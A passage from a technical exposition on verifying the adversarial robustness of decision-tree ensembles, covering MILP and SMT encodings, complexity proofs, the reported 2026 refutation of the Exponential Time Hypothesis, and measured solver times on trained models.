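L0 counts the changed features, and L2 is the Euclidean distance, which the program minimises in squared form. Moving from one interval to the next flips one test variable, so a weighted sum of test variables plus a constant reproduces each set of interval costs. If p1 stands for the test x1 < 3.5 and p2 for x1 < 5, the L1 cost of x1 is 1 − p2 + 0.5·p1. With q1 for x2 < 3 and q2 for x2 < 4, the L1 cost of x2 is 2 − q1 − q2.

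For L0, L1 and L2, the objective is the sum of the costs over all features. For L∞, the program adds a variable t, requires every feature's L1 cost to be at most t, and minimises t.

Because the squares are constants here, the program stays linear even for the Euclidean distance. An SMT encoding could use the same precomputed costs.

The interval x1 < 3.5 excludes its endpoint, so reaching it from 4 requires a move of slightly more than 0.5. Kantchelian and colleagues add a guard value of 10⁻⁴ in such cases, which makes the distance 0.5001. Their general equations for the weights contain a slip that shifts some distances by one interval. Taken literally, the equations would assign x1 a distance of 1 for staying at 4 and 0 for dropping below 3.5. The worked example in the paper uses the correct distances.

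### The two-tree model as a MILP

With each leaf's name standing for its variable, the constraints for the two-tree model are:

```
p1 ≤ p2   and   q1 ≤ q2                       (ordering)
A1 + A2 + A3 = 1   and   B1 + B2 + B3 = 1     (one leaf per tree)
A1 + A2 ≤ p2 ≤ 1 − A3                         (tree A, x1 < 5)
A1 ≤ q1 ≤ 1 − A2                              (tree A, x2 < 3)
B1 ≤ p1 ≤ 1 − (B2 + B3)                       (tree B, x1 < 3.5)
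B2 ≤ q2 ≤ 1 − B3                              (tree B, x2 < 4)
p1, p2, q1, q2 are 0 or 1; leaf variables lie between 0 and 1
```

We can answer the local robustness query at ε = 1.5 by maximising the score within the ε-box and checking whether the maximum is positive. In the box, x2 is at most 3.5, so the test x2 < 4 always passes and q2 = 1. The last tree constraint then gives B3 = 0.

We now drop the whole-number restriction and solve the LP relaxation. In tree B, B1 = p1 and B2 = 1 − p1, so the tree contributes

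p1 − 2(1 − p1) = 3·p1 − 2.

In tree A, A3 = 1 − p2, and A1 and A2 share the remaining p2. The highest score puts all of it on A2, which q1 = 0 allows. Tree A then contributes

(1 − p2) − 2·p2 = 1 − 3·p2.

The sum is 3(p1 − p2) − 1, which can't exceed −1 because p1 ≤ p2. The relaxation allows every actual input, so this bound proves that the model is robust at (4, 2) for ε = 1.5, and the solver doesn't need to branch.

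Without the ordering constraint, the solver can set p1 = 1 and p2 = 0, which selects the infeasible pair A3 and B1 and raises the maximum to +2. Branching would not remove the error, because p1 and p2 are already integers. Only the ordering constraints rule out such pairs.

### Why the formulation avoids big-M constants

A more familiar way to write the program keeps x1 as a variable and ties it to the tests with a large constant M. For the test x1 < 5, the constraints would be

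x1 ≤ 5 + M(1 − p2) and x1 ≥ 5 − M·p2,

leaving aside the strict inequality. When p2 is 1, the first constraint applies and M makes the second one harmless. When p2 is 0, the roles swap.

With whole-number test variables, this gives the right answer, but the relaxation is much weaker. If we replace the ordering constraint with such constraints for both tests on x1, p1 − p2 can be as large as 1 − 1.5/M, so the relaxed maximum at ε = 1.5 becomes 2 − 4.5/M. The smallest valid M for this box is 2.5, which gives +0.2. With M = 100, the bound is about +1.96, almost as weak as with no ordering constraint. A positive bound doesn't settle the question, so the solver has to branch.

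Big-M constants also cause numerical trouble. Gurobi, the commercial MILP solver that Kantchelian and colleagues used, by default accepts values within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number as integers. Its documentation page *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the example x ≤ 10⁶·y, where y must be 0 or 1. The solver treats y = 0.0000099999 as 0, even though the constraint then allows x = 9.999.

Kantchelian and colleagues use a slightly more complex encoding to avoid these constants. They report that it gives tight relaxations and acceptable running times on common models, although the solver could not handle a model they had trained to resist attacks. Later formulations, such as those in *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees* (2023), tighten the relaxation further.

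### Finding the minimal perturbation

To find r* directly, we drop the ε-box and add the score constraint and the L∞ costs:

```
minimise t
−3·A1 − 2·A2 + A3 + B1 − 2·B2 + 0.5·B3 ≥ 0    (score)
1 − p2 + 0.5·p1 ≤ t                           (change in x1)
2 − q1 − q2 ≤ t                               (change in x2)
```

The relaxation is much looser for this objective. Its minimum is t = 0.8, with p1 = p2 = 0.4 and q1 = q2 = 0.6. Tree A puts weight 0.4 on A2 and 0.6 on A3, while tree B puts 0.4 on B1, 0.2 on B2 and 0.4 on B3. The weighted score is exactly zero. No actual input can be split across leaves like this, but 0.8 is a valid lower bound on r*.

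Branching on q2 solves the program. If q2 = 1, then B3 = 0, and by the algebra above the score is at most −1, so this branch has no solution. If q2 = 0, the ordering constraint gives q1 = 0, and x2 must change by 2. Setting p1 = p2 = 0 then selects A3 and B3, which gives a score of +1.5 and requires x1 to change by 1. The minimum is therefore t = 2, and the nearest point in the chosen intervals is (5, 4), the same counterexample as before.

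The same test values are optimal for the other distances, since no other leaf combination has a positive score. The L0 distance is 2, the L1 distance is 3, and the Euclidean distance is √5, or about 2.24.

### One optimum or several yes/no answers

The MILP returns r* in one run, whereas an SMT solver needs a binary search. Chen and colleagues use ten search steps, which, starting from the range 0 to 1, narrow r* to an interval about 0.001 wide. That is too coarse for the web-spam model mentioned earlier, whose average r* was 0.00076.

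Under L∞, r* always equals the distance from some feature value to one of that feature's thresholds, so the search can be exact if it considers only those distances. For (4, 2), the only candidates are 0.5, 1 and 2. A query has no solution at ε = 1.5 but has one at ε = 2.5, so r* = 2. A model with 2,280 distinct tests needs at most 12 queries. Several SMT solvers can also optimise an objective directly, though their standard input language, SMT-LIB, has no official extension for this yet, according to *A Proposal for an OMT Extension to SMT-LIB* by Tsiskaridze, Reynolds and colleagues.

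MILP has a clearer advantage when time runs out. An interrupted run that minimises distance leaves a lower bound from the relaxations and, if the solver has found a counterexample, an upper bound. An interrupted SMT query gives no answer, although the completed steps of a binary search still bound the distance. Chandra and colleagues recommend MILP for their own problem partly because one can stop Gurobi at any time and keep the best result so far.

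Exact distances also allow comparisons between models. Kantchelian and colleagues took 100 images of handwritten twos and sixes and measured how much each had to change to fool each of seven models. The boosted trees and the random forest needed the smallest changes under all four distance measures, despite being among the most accurate models. The distances for a neural network and a kernel support vector machine came from attacks, which give only upper bounds, so those two models may be less robust than they appear. The results therefore establish that the tree ensembles are less robust only in comparison with the three other models that have exact distances.

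If only one ε matters, the solver does not need to find r*. It can instead maximise the score within the ε-box and stop as soon as it finds a positive score or its upper bound falls below zero.

### Learned clauses and relaxation bounds

SMT and mixed-integer solvers differ in how they use the score equation to discard leaf combinations. To bound a sum of tree outputs, an SMT solver adds up the highest weight still possible in each tree. At ε = 1.5 in the two-tree model, this gives 1 + 1 = +2, so the solver has to start choosing leaves. A mixed-integer solver's LP relaxation combines the ordering constraints with the weights and gives a bound of −1 before the solver chooses any leaves.

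An SMT solver also learns little from conflicts in the score equation. In the design by Dutertre and de Moura, the explanation for such a conflict contains a bound for every variable in the equation. With 100 trees, the learned clause has about 100 entries and excludes few combinations beyond the one that failed. By comparison, a conflict between two tests on the same feature gives a clause with only two entries.

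SMT solvers should therefore do best when a few tests determine the answer, as when ε is small and pruning has left only a few leaves per tree. Each step of their search also takes little computation, whereas a MILP solver usually solves a linear program at every node. MILP should do best on large boosted models, where hundreds of trees each add a little to the score and no small set of tests is enough to prove that the total stays negative. This advantage depends on a tight relaxation, and the relaxation can be loose even with two trees, as the bound of 0.8 for a true distance of 2 shows.

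The division isn't strict. SCIP 10.0 also learns new constraints from conflicts, and Dutertre and de Moura add cutting planes when some variables must be whole numbers.

### Exact fractions and numerical tolerance

Most SMT solvers store numbers as exact fractions, while almost all MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept small constraint violations. By default, Gurobi allows violations of up to 10⁻⁶ for constraints and 10⁻⁵ for integer variables. Its documentation describes a "gray zone" of slightly infeasible solutions that the solver may accept but does not search for. If a problem's only solutions are in this zone, Gurobi can report it as feasible in one run and infeasible in another.

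In a tree ensemble, if the solver accepts a test variable of 0.00001 as 0, a small part of a tree's output can come from the wrong leaf. With 100 trees whose leaf weights differ by up to 1, this can shift the score by 0.001, about three times the floating-point error computed earlier for a model of that size. These errors mostly produce false counterexamples or an r* that is too low. To catch them, one can round the test variables to 0 or 1, recompute the leaves and the score, and run the model on the resulting input.

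A wrong proof of robustness is harder to notice. It can occur if rounding makes a relaxation bound look better than it is and the solver discards a branch that contains a counterexample. SCIP 10.0's exact mode prevents this and can also write a certificate of its search, which independent programs can check. One of these checkers has been formally verified. The certificate does not cover the simplifications that the solver makes before the search. The exact mode is also typically about ten times slower than the default mode. With a limit of two hours per run, it solved 161 benchmark runs, while the default mode solved 342.

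SMT solvers can use exact fractions on this problem with little extra computation. Monniaux (2009), in *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure*, observes that exact simplex works well on sparse constraints with small coefficients and slows down on dense ones with large coefficients. A robustness query under L∞ has a single equation whose coefficients are all 1 or −1, so it should be one of the easier cases. This low overhead is a strong argument for SMT when a proof must pass outside checking.

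The guard value of 10⁻⁴ is a separate source of error. SMT solvers don't need a fixed guard because they handle strict inequalities symbolically. In the MILP, the guard is negligible for a distance of 2, but it would be 13% of the web-spam model's average r*. If two thresholds of a feature are less than 10⁻⁴ apart, stepping below one by the guard value can also cross the other and put the returned input in a different leaf from the one the solver selected.

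### Extra conditions on the input

Many datasets represent a category, such as a blood group, by several 0/1 features of which exactly one is 1. A solver that treats them as independent may return a counterexample with two blood groups. Kantchelian and colleagues prevent this with a single equation. If pᵢ is the variable for the test xᵢ < 0.5 and there are K such features, then

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = K − 1,

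because all but one of the tests must pass. In an SMT formula, the equivalent is to restrict each feature to 0 or 1 and require the features to add up to 1. The MILP can also give each feature its own price, for instance to reflect how hard it is for an attacker to change.

Relations between numerical features are easier to express in SMT. If total income must equal salary plus other income, the SMT formula needs only that equation. The MILP has no variables for the feature values, so one must add them and link them to the tests. This requires finite bounds on each feature and brings back constraints much like the big-M ones. SMT formulas can also contain "or" and "if" directly, whereas a MILP usually needs extra 0/1 variables.

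## What the complexity proofs say about trees, depth and features

Doubling the number of trees roughly doubles the size of the SMT formula and the mixed-integer program, but the number of leaf combinations grows much faster. K trees with n leaves each have nᴷ combinations, so each added tree multiplies the count by n. Adding one level of depth to every tree doubles n, which multiplies the count by 2ᴷ. For example, 100 full trees of depth 5 have 32¹⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, and 100 full trees of depth 6 have 2⁶⁰⁰.

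Many of these may be infeasible. In the two-tree example, seven of the nine combinations are feasible. The thresholds 3.5 and 5 split x1 into three intervals, and 3 and 4 do the same for x2, which gives nine rectangular cells. All inputs in a cell get the same test results and therefore the same leaf combination, so at most nine combinations can be feasible. Some cells share a combination, though. For example, when x1 < 3.5, tree B never tests x2, so the cells on either side of x2 = 4 have the same combination. Two pairs of cells merge in this way, which leaves seven combinations.

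The number of feasible combinations therefore never exceeds the number of cells. Verification is easy when either number is small, and it is sometimes easy even when both are very large.

### Writing 3-SAT as a tree ensemble

NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Robustness queries are in NP because anyone can check a counterexample by running the model. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

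Kantchelian and colleagues prove NP-completeness by translating 3-SAT, the standard problem of this kind. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", each with three true/false variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. The translation has one feature per variable, where a value above 0.5 means "true", and one tree of depth 3 per clause. With m clauses, the tree for the clause above is:

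```
a > 0.5 ?
├── true:  +1
└── false: b > 0.5 ?
           ├── true:  c > 0.5 ?
           │          ├── true:  +1
           │          └── false: −m
           └── false: +1
```

The clause is false on only one path, which ends in the leaf with weight −m. An assignment that satisfies every clause has a score of m, and one that violates any clause has a score of at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. An input with a positive score therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

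This proof concerns the whole domain and doesn't mention a distance, but a local query is no easier. Start from the input with every feature at 0 and set ε = 0.6. Every feature can then cross 0.5, so the ε-box contains every assignment. (If the starting input already has a positive score, the formula is satisfiable and there is nothing left to ask.)

The hardness doesn't depend on the lopsided weight −m. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) gives a version of the proof for forests that vote, in which k trees represent the clauses and another k − 1 trees are single leaves that always vote "false". "True" then wins only if all k clause trees vote for it.

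*Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017) proves that maximising a tree ensemble's score is NP-hard even with trees of depth 1 and 2. The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that includes at least one end of every link. Each point gets a depth-1 tree that outputs −1 if the set includes the point and 0 otherwise. Each link gets a depth-2 tree that outputs a large penalty if the set includes neither of its ends.

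For a triangle, with three points and three links, the penalty for missing a link is −4. Choosing two points touches all three links and scores −2. Choosing one point misses a link and scores −1 − 4 = −5, and choosing all three scores −3. The highest score is −2, so the smallest cover has two points. Adding a constant to the score turns this into a robustness query. If the constant is 2.5, a positive score exists if and only if two points are enough.

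In both constructions, the number of trees and the number of features grow with the problem. If either stays fixed, the query becomes polynomial.

### One tree, and a fixed number of trees

For a single tree, Chen and colleagues find r* by computing each leaf's box and its distance from the input, then taking the smallest distance among the leaves of the other class. Under L∞, the distance to a box is the largest amount by which any feature lies outside its interval. For tree A alone with the input (4, 2), the only positive leaf is A3, which starts at x1 = 5, so r* = 1. For tree B alone, B1 is 0.5 away and B3 is 2 away, so r* = 0.5. The two trees together have r* = 2, more than either has alone, because flipping one tree isn't enough to outweigh the other.

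Writing out all the boxes takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. A faster version moves down the tree and tracks only the distance from the input to the current box. A test can narrow an interval but never widen it, so the distance never decreases, and one comparison per node updates it. The running time is then proportional to the number of nodes alone.

In principle this algorithm handles ensembles too, because we can merge any ensemble into one tree. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) describes a construction that attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. For a boosted model, each final leaf gets the sum of the leaf weights on its path. Merging trees A and B gives nine leaves, two of which no input can reach. Merging K trees gives up to nᴷ leaves, so an algorithm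 that takes time linear in the size of the merged tree takes time exponential in K in the worst case.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, analyse a close relative of the robustness query: if certain features keep their values, can any change to the others alter the prediction? This is equivalent to setting ε to zero for some features and to infinity for the rest. Proving that the answer is "no" is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete, even if every tree has constant size. With the number of trees K fixed, nᴷ is a polynomial in n and the problem takes polynomial time. The exponent probably has to rise with K, because the problem is coW[1]-complete with K as the parameter, and complexity theorists don't expect such problems to have an algorithm with a fixed exponent.

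Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. The effect on the count is large even when the total number of leaves stays at 3,200:

| Trees | Depth | Leaf combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 2¹⁷⁵ |
| 100 | 5 | 2⁵⁰⁰ |
| 400 | 3 | 2¹²⁰⁰ |
| 1,600 | 1 | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |

The advice needs two qualifications. The first model is only relatively easier, because no computer can enumerate 2¹⁷⁵ combinations either. The last model has by far the most combinations, but it is the easiest of the four to verify under L∞ because a shortcut exists for trees of depth 1.

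### Few features

An ensemble with hundreds of trees can still be tractable to verify if it has few features, because when every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a common point.

This holds because, for each feature, the box interval with the highest lower end overlaps the one with the lowest upper end. Any value in that overlap lies within every box's interval for that feature. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a point inside every box. Other shapes lack this property. For example, three long planks laid in a triangle overlap at the corners, but no point lies under all three.

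Chen and colleagues use the property to turn verification into a graph problem. Every leaf whose box meets the ε-box becomes a node, and two leaves from different trees get an edge if their boxes overlap. A feasible leaf combination is a K-clique, a set of K nodes with an edge between every two of them. The query is whether any K-clique has a positive total weight. If we ignore the ε-box, the graph of the two-tree model has six nodes and seven edges, one for each feasible pair.

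The exact algorithm builds the cliques one tree at a time. It keeps a list of the feasible combinations of leaves from the trees processed so far, each with its common box, and intersects every box with every leaf of the next tree. Without the box property, it would have to check each new leaf against every earlier leaf in the combination. The amount of computation depends on how many partial combinations are feasible, which may be far fewer than nᴷ.

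A graph with m nodes that represent boxes in d dimensions has at most on the order of (2m)ᵈ maximal cliques. An ensemble has up to Kn leaves, so exact verification takes at most

min{ O(nᴷ), O((2Kn)ᵈ) }

steps, where O(…) leaves out constant factors. For a fixed number of features, the second term is a polynomial in the size of the model.

Counting cells shows the role of d more concretely. The 100 full trees of depth 5 have 31 tests each, or 3,100 thresholds in total. If these are spread evenly over four features, each feature has 775 thresholds and 776 intervals, so there are 776⁴ cells, or about 3.6 × 10¹¹. An uneven spread gives fewer. Every feasible combination fills at least one cell, so at most that many of the 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations are feasible. Running the model once in each cell, at a million runs per second, would take about four days.

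The number of cells rises steeply with d. Ten features give 311¹⁰ cells, or about 8 × 10²⁴. One hundred features, with 31 thresholds each, give 32¹⁰⁰ cells, the same as the number of leaf combinations. When thresholds are spread evenly across features, there are fewer cells than leaf combinations only if the model has fewer features than trees.

A local query involves only the cells that meet the ε-box. If the box crosses two thresholds on each of ten features, it meets 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells, and a laptop could try them all. But in an image model with 784 pixels, crossing just one threshold per pixel gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells.

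### Trees of depth 1

A tree of depth 1, or decision stump, has one test and two leaves. Whether an ensemble of stumps is easy to verify depends on the question:

| Question | Depth-1 trees | Deeper trees |
|---|---|---|
| Local query under L∞ | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Local query under L0 | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Local query under L1 or L2 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Can a given feature change the class of some input? | NP-hard | NP-hard |

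The L∞ algorithm comes from Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*. Each stump depends on one feature, so we can group the stumps by feature and write the score as

score(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d).

The features move independently under L∞, so the highest score in the ε-box is the sum of the separate functions' maximum values. Going through a feature's thresholds in order gives its function's maximum. Sorting the thresholds is the slowest part, so T stumps take on the order of T log T steps. A depth-2 tree can break this separation because it can depend on two features jointly, as the link trees in the vertex cover proof do. The best value of one feature then depends on the other.

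Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓₚ-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, settle the other distances. Under L0, which limits how many features may change, one computes the largest possible gain from each feature and changes the features with the largest gains. Under L1 and L2, the features share one budget, and the query becomes the knapsack problem of packing the most value into a limited weight. Suppose the original score is −9.5 and there are three stumps:

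| Feature | Distance to its threshold | Gain in score from crossing |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 4 |
| x2 | 4 | 5 |
| x3 | 5 | 6 |

Under L∞ with ε = 5, all three features can cross their thresholds, which raises the score by 15. Under L1 with ε = 8, only some pairs fit within the limit. Choosing features by gain per unit of distance selects x1 and x2, which raises the score by 9, to −0.5. The only counterexample changes x1 and x3, which takes a distance of exactly 8 and raises the score by 10, to 0.5. Trying every subset is easy with three features, but T features have 2ᵀ subsets.

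The printed proof by Wang and colleagues has a small error when a total exactly equals its limit. For whole-number values, shifting the target by one half and counting a value equal to the threshold as crossing it fixes the error. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that L1 and L2 queries remain NP-hard even for "large-spread" ensembles, which are restricted to make verification easier.

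The last row of the table covers feature sensitivity, the problem of deciding whether two inputs that differ only in a given feature can get different classes. This matters for fairness, for instance if the feature is an applicant's sex. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for stumps. An earlier proof needed trees of depth 3.

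The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some subset of a list of integers adds up to exactly k. Each integer u gets a 0/1 feature and a stump that outputs u if the feature is 1 and 0 otherwise. One more 0/1 feature, f, has a stump that outputs −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5. For the integers 3, 5 and 8 and the target k = 11, choosing 3 and 8 gives a score of −0.5 or +0.5 depending on f, so f can change the class. For k = 12, no subset adds up to the target. The closest sums are 11, which gives a negative score for both values of f, and 13, which gives a positive score for both.

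Stumps are easy for local queries but hard for sensitivity because a local query fixes one of the two inputs. The original class is then known, so one only has to push the score as far as possible in one direction, and each feature's value can be chosen separately. Sensitivity leaves both inputs free. The features they share must bring the rest of the score into the narrow window where f decides the class, and setting every feature to its extreme would usually overshoot that window. Choosing from given numbers so that their sum lands in a window is the subset-sum problem. If there are only a few features besides f, one can try all their combinations, and Varshney and colleagues show that the problem for stumps is then solvable in polynomial time.

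A question with two free inputs can still be easy. One example is whether raising one feature can ever lower the score, as in Kumar's check on earthquake shaking. In a stump model, the contributions of all the other features cancel when we subtract one score from the other, so only the stumps on that feature matter. Sensitivity is hard because it concerns the sign of the score rather than its change.

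The subset-sum proof also depends on integers with many digits. If all leaf weights are multiples of 0.000001 between −1 and 1, the score of 100 stumps can take only about 200 million values, and a program can tabulate which of them the shared features can produce. The 3-SAT proof does not need integers with many digits, because its only leaf weights are +1 and −m.

### Worst cases and trained models

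NP-completeness is a worst-case result for ensembles of unlimited size, so it doesn't establish whether gradient boosting ever produces the hard ones. Kantchelian and colleagues note that models from common training methods may be easy in practice.

Trained ensembles probably differ somewhat from the 3-SAT ensembles in the proofs, where a single leaf can cancel all the other trees combined and the answer may depend on one assignment among billions. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce such a structure. A trained model may have so many counterexamples near an input that a solver soon finds one, or a score so far from zero that a crude bound rules out any. But hard instances also occur outside the proofs, as Kantchelian and colleagues found with their attack-resistant model.

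A polynomial bound doesn't guarantee a usable verifier either. For the four-feature model above, (2Kn)ᵈ is 6,400⁴, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁵. The proofs are more useful for identifying changes to a model that could help, such as using fewer trees, fewer features, or trees of depth 1. Reducing the depth from 6 to 3 lowers the count but leaves the problem NP-complete.

### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

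NP-completeness also leaves open how slow the worst case has to be. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but there might still be one whose running time grows like 2 to the power √K. For K = 100, that would be about a thousand steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for 2ᴷ.

To rule out such algorithms, researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cv) steps on formulas with v variables. The translation by Kantchelian and colleagues turns v variables into v features, so if ETH holds, exact verification must take exponential time in the number of features.

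ETH is false. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations in October 2026. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

2^( O( v · log log v / √(log v) ) ),

which for large enough v is below 2^(cv) for every c > 0. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments, and an internal Claude model found its core without human input. Both companies formalised their results in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Simpler refutations followed within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports another from late November.

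The NP-completeness of verification never depended on ETH, and P versus NP remains open. But the claim that exact verification must take exponential time has lost its support. So has the part of the argument about the number of trees that used ETH to show that the exponent in the search for a k-clique must grow in proportion to k. These claims may still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false.

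The new algorithm improves the theoretical bound for some ensembles. If tree depth and the number of bits per leaf weight are fixed, we can write a local query under L∞ as a formula with one variable per test, plus roughly a hundred per tree to add up 32-bit weights in binary. The number of variables is then proportional to the number of trees, K, so the running time grows more slowly than 2^(cK) for every c > 0. This doesn't work for every problem in NP. For example, Fortnow notes that the result gives nothing new for subset-sum, because translating subset-sum into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

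None of this gives a faster verifier in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that OpenAI's algorithm does only exhaustive search below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula of that size. On a real ensemble, the algorithm would try every assignment to thousands of variables, while SMT and MILP solvers rule out most combinations without trying them. The running-time bound also improves very slowly as the number of variables, v, grows. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent equals v at 65,536 variables and is still 0.75v at 2⁶⁴.

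## Measured solving times as ensembles grow

The complexity proofs do not establish how long a solver takes on models that people actually train, so researchers measure this by keeping the solver and the encoding fixed and varying the number or depth of the trees. Solving times rise steeply, though far more slowly than the number of leaf combinations. Solving times for models of equal size can also differ by a factor of ten or more.

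### Digits, traffic signs and house prices

Einziger and colleagues tested VeriGB in 2019 with Z3, a widely used SMT solver. They trained boosted models on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ran a local robustness query on each of 200 images, 20 per digit. The time limit was ten minutes per image, on a machine with 36 cores. For ε = 1, which lets every pixel change by one step on a 256-step scale, the outcomes were:

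| Depth | Trees | Proved robust | Timeout | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 16.5% | 0% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 50 | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| 3 | 100 | 39.5% | 0.5% | 60% |
| 8 | 20 | 39.5% | 0% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 53.5% | 6% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 100 | 29% | 41.5% | 29.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 39.5% | 0% | 60.5% |
| 10 | 50 | 53% | 8.5% | 38.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 15% | 60% | 25% |

The tree counts are probably per digit, because the library used trains one tree per class in each boosting round. The largest model would then have 1,000 trees in total.

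At depth 10, the timeout rate rises from 0% with 20 trees to 8.5% with 50 and 60% with 100. With 100 trees, it rises from 0.5% at depth 3 to 41.5% at depth 8 and 60% at depth 10. These rates measure only the share of images that needed more than ten minutes, so the sevenfold rise in timeouts from 50 to 100 trees could reflect a much smaller or larger rise in solving time.

Einziger and colleagues conclude that shallow models are easier to verify. That holds for a fixed number of trees, but shallow models need more trees to reach the same accuracy. They also report five digit models with accuracies between 95.6% and 95.8%:

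| Trees | Depth | Proved robust | Timeout | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 53% | 3% | 44% |
| 65 | 5 | 52% | 1% | 47% |
| 40 | 7 | 52% | 0.5% | 47.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 39.5% | 0% | 60.5% |
| 18 | 20 | 27.5% | 0% | 72.5% |

Here the deepest models have no timeouts and the shallowest has the most, which agrees with Bassan and colleagues' advice to prefer a few deep trees. The evidence is weak, since 3% is only six images. The two deepest models are also the least robust, and a solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, so they may be faster for that reason alone.

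Results on the other two datasets were quite different. The traffic-sign images have 3,072 features and 43 classes, yet only 1% of queries timed out, even for large models, so the number of features can't be what made the digit models hard. Einziger and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may be that most signs lie further from a change of class, since the solver found counterexamples for only 10% to 22% of them.

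The house-price models had 50 to 500 trees, with depths from 3 to 10. The query was whether changing a house's floor areas by up to 160 square feet could move the predicted price by $100,000 or more. No query timed out on models with fewer than 500 trees, but 16% timed out on models with 500. These queries were simpler than the digit queries because only the six features that measure floor area could change, and because a model that predicts a number has no rival classes to check.

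### One proof on larger and larger models

In another 2019 study using Z3, Sato and colleagues report solving times for a house-price model with seven features. The queries cover the model's whole domain. The cleanest measurements are for the property that the predicted price always stays below 10 million. This property held in every run that finished, so each time listed below is for a single solver call that ended in a proof. The runs were on a desktop PC with a 24-hour time limit.

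| Trees (depth 3) | Time in seconds | Depth (100 trees) | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 160 | 2.1 | 3 | 0.94 |
| 180 | 57 | 5 | 15 |
| 200 | 648 | 7 | 207 |
| 250 | 6,966 | 9 | 2,464 |
| 300 | 52,133 | 11 | 7,602 |
| 320 | 72,109 | 14 | 55,320 |
| 330 | timeout | 15 | timeout |

Going from 100 to 320 trees makes the formula about three times as long and makes the proof take about 77,000 times as long. Even so, the solver avoids nearly all of the work that checking every combination of leaves would require. If each tree has its full eight leaves, the 220 extra trees multiply the number of combinations by 8²²⁰, or about 10¹⁹⁹.

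The solving time barely changes up to 160 trees, then rises 300-fold by 200 trees. This is probably because the sum of the highest leaf weights in each tree passes 10 million. An SMT solver can use this sum as a simple upper bound on the price. Every new tree raises the sum, even if the highest price the model can output stays the same. While the sum is below 10 million, the property follows without any search. Above that, the solver has to check which high leaves are compatible. The paper doesn't report the sums, so this explanation is untested.

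From 200 trees on, solving time grows more like the tenth power of the number of trees than like an exponential. At that rate, doubling the number of trees still makes the proof take about 1,000 times as long.

Each extra level of depth multiplies the solving time by 2.8 on average, though it can multiply the number of leaf combinations by 2¹⁰⁰. The solving time grows by a factor of about 3.8 per level up to depth 9 and about 1.9 per level after that. Beyond depth 9, the trees probably no longer fill each new level, because the dataset has only about 22,000 houses and a leaf needs some training examples to split.

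The number of features had a weaker and less regular effect. For the same property, solving time stayed between 0.36 and 0.95 seconds as the number of features rose from 2 to 18. But this property was easy at that model size, so a strong effect was unlikely to appear.

Sato and colleagues put the practical limit of their method at about 200 trees and a depth below 5. The table includes values well above both because the limit applies to a longer procedure, which calls the solver hundreds or thousands of times to map the inputs that violate a property. At depth 5, the procedure took about 70 hours for one property, although an average call took 46 seconds.

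Three of the same researchers returned to the problem in Kuruma, Myojin and colleagues (2022), *Formal Verification of AI Model Bahaviors Trained by XGBoost Machine-learning Method*. They write that verification still often fails to finish in a practical time.

### Growth with MILP solvers

The MILP formulation by Kantchelian and colleagues handled much larger models as early as 2016, at least on a two-class task. Their comparison of seven models included a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4, and Gurobi found its exact minimal perturbations. The attack-resistant model mentioned earlier also has 1,000 trees, but the solver had not finished on it after a day on a six-core machine.

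The attack-resistant model differs from the ordinary one in three ways. Its trees have depth 6, its learning rate is 0.01 instead of 0.02, and its training used more than 11 million adversarial examples in total. The learning rate is the factor by which boosting shrinks each new tree's contribution, so a lower rate spreads the score over more trees. The experiment doesn't show which of the three differences made the model hard to verify.

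For this model, Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best counterexample the solver had found after an hour, whose distance is only an upper bound on r*. The model appeared more robust than the ordinary one under L0, but a longer search might have found counterexamples with fewer changed pixels. Under the other three distances it appeared less robust, and those results are more reliable because a longer search can only lower an upper bound that is already below the ordinary model's exact value.

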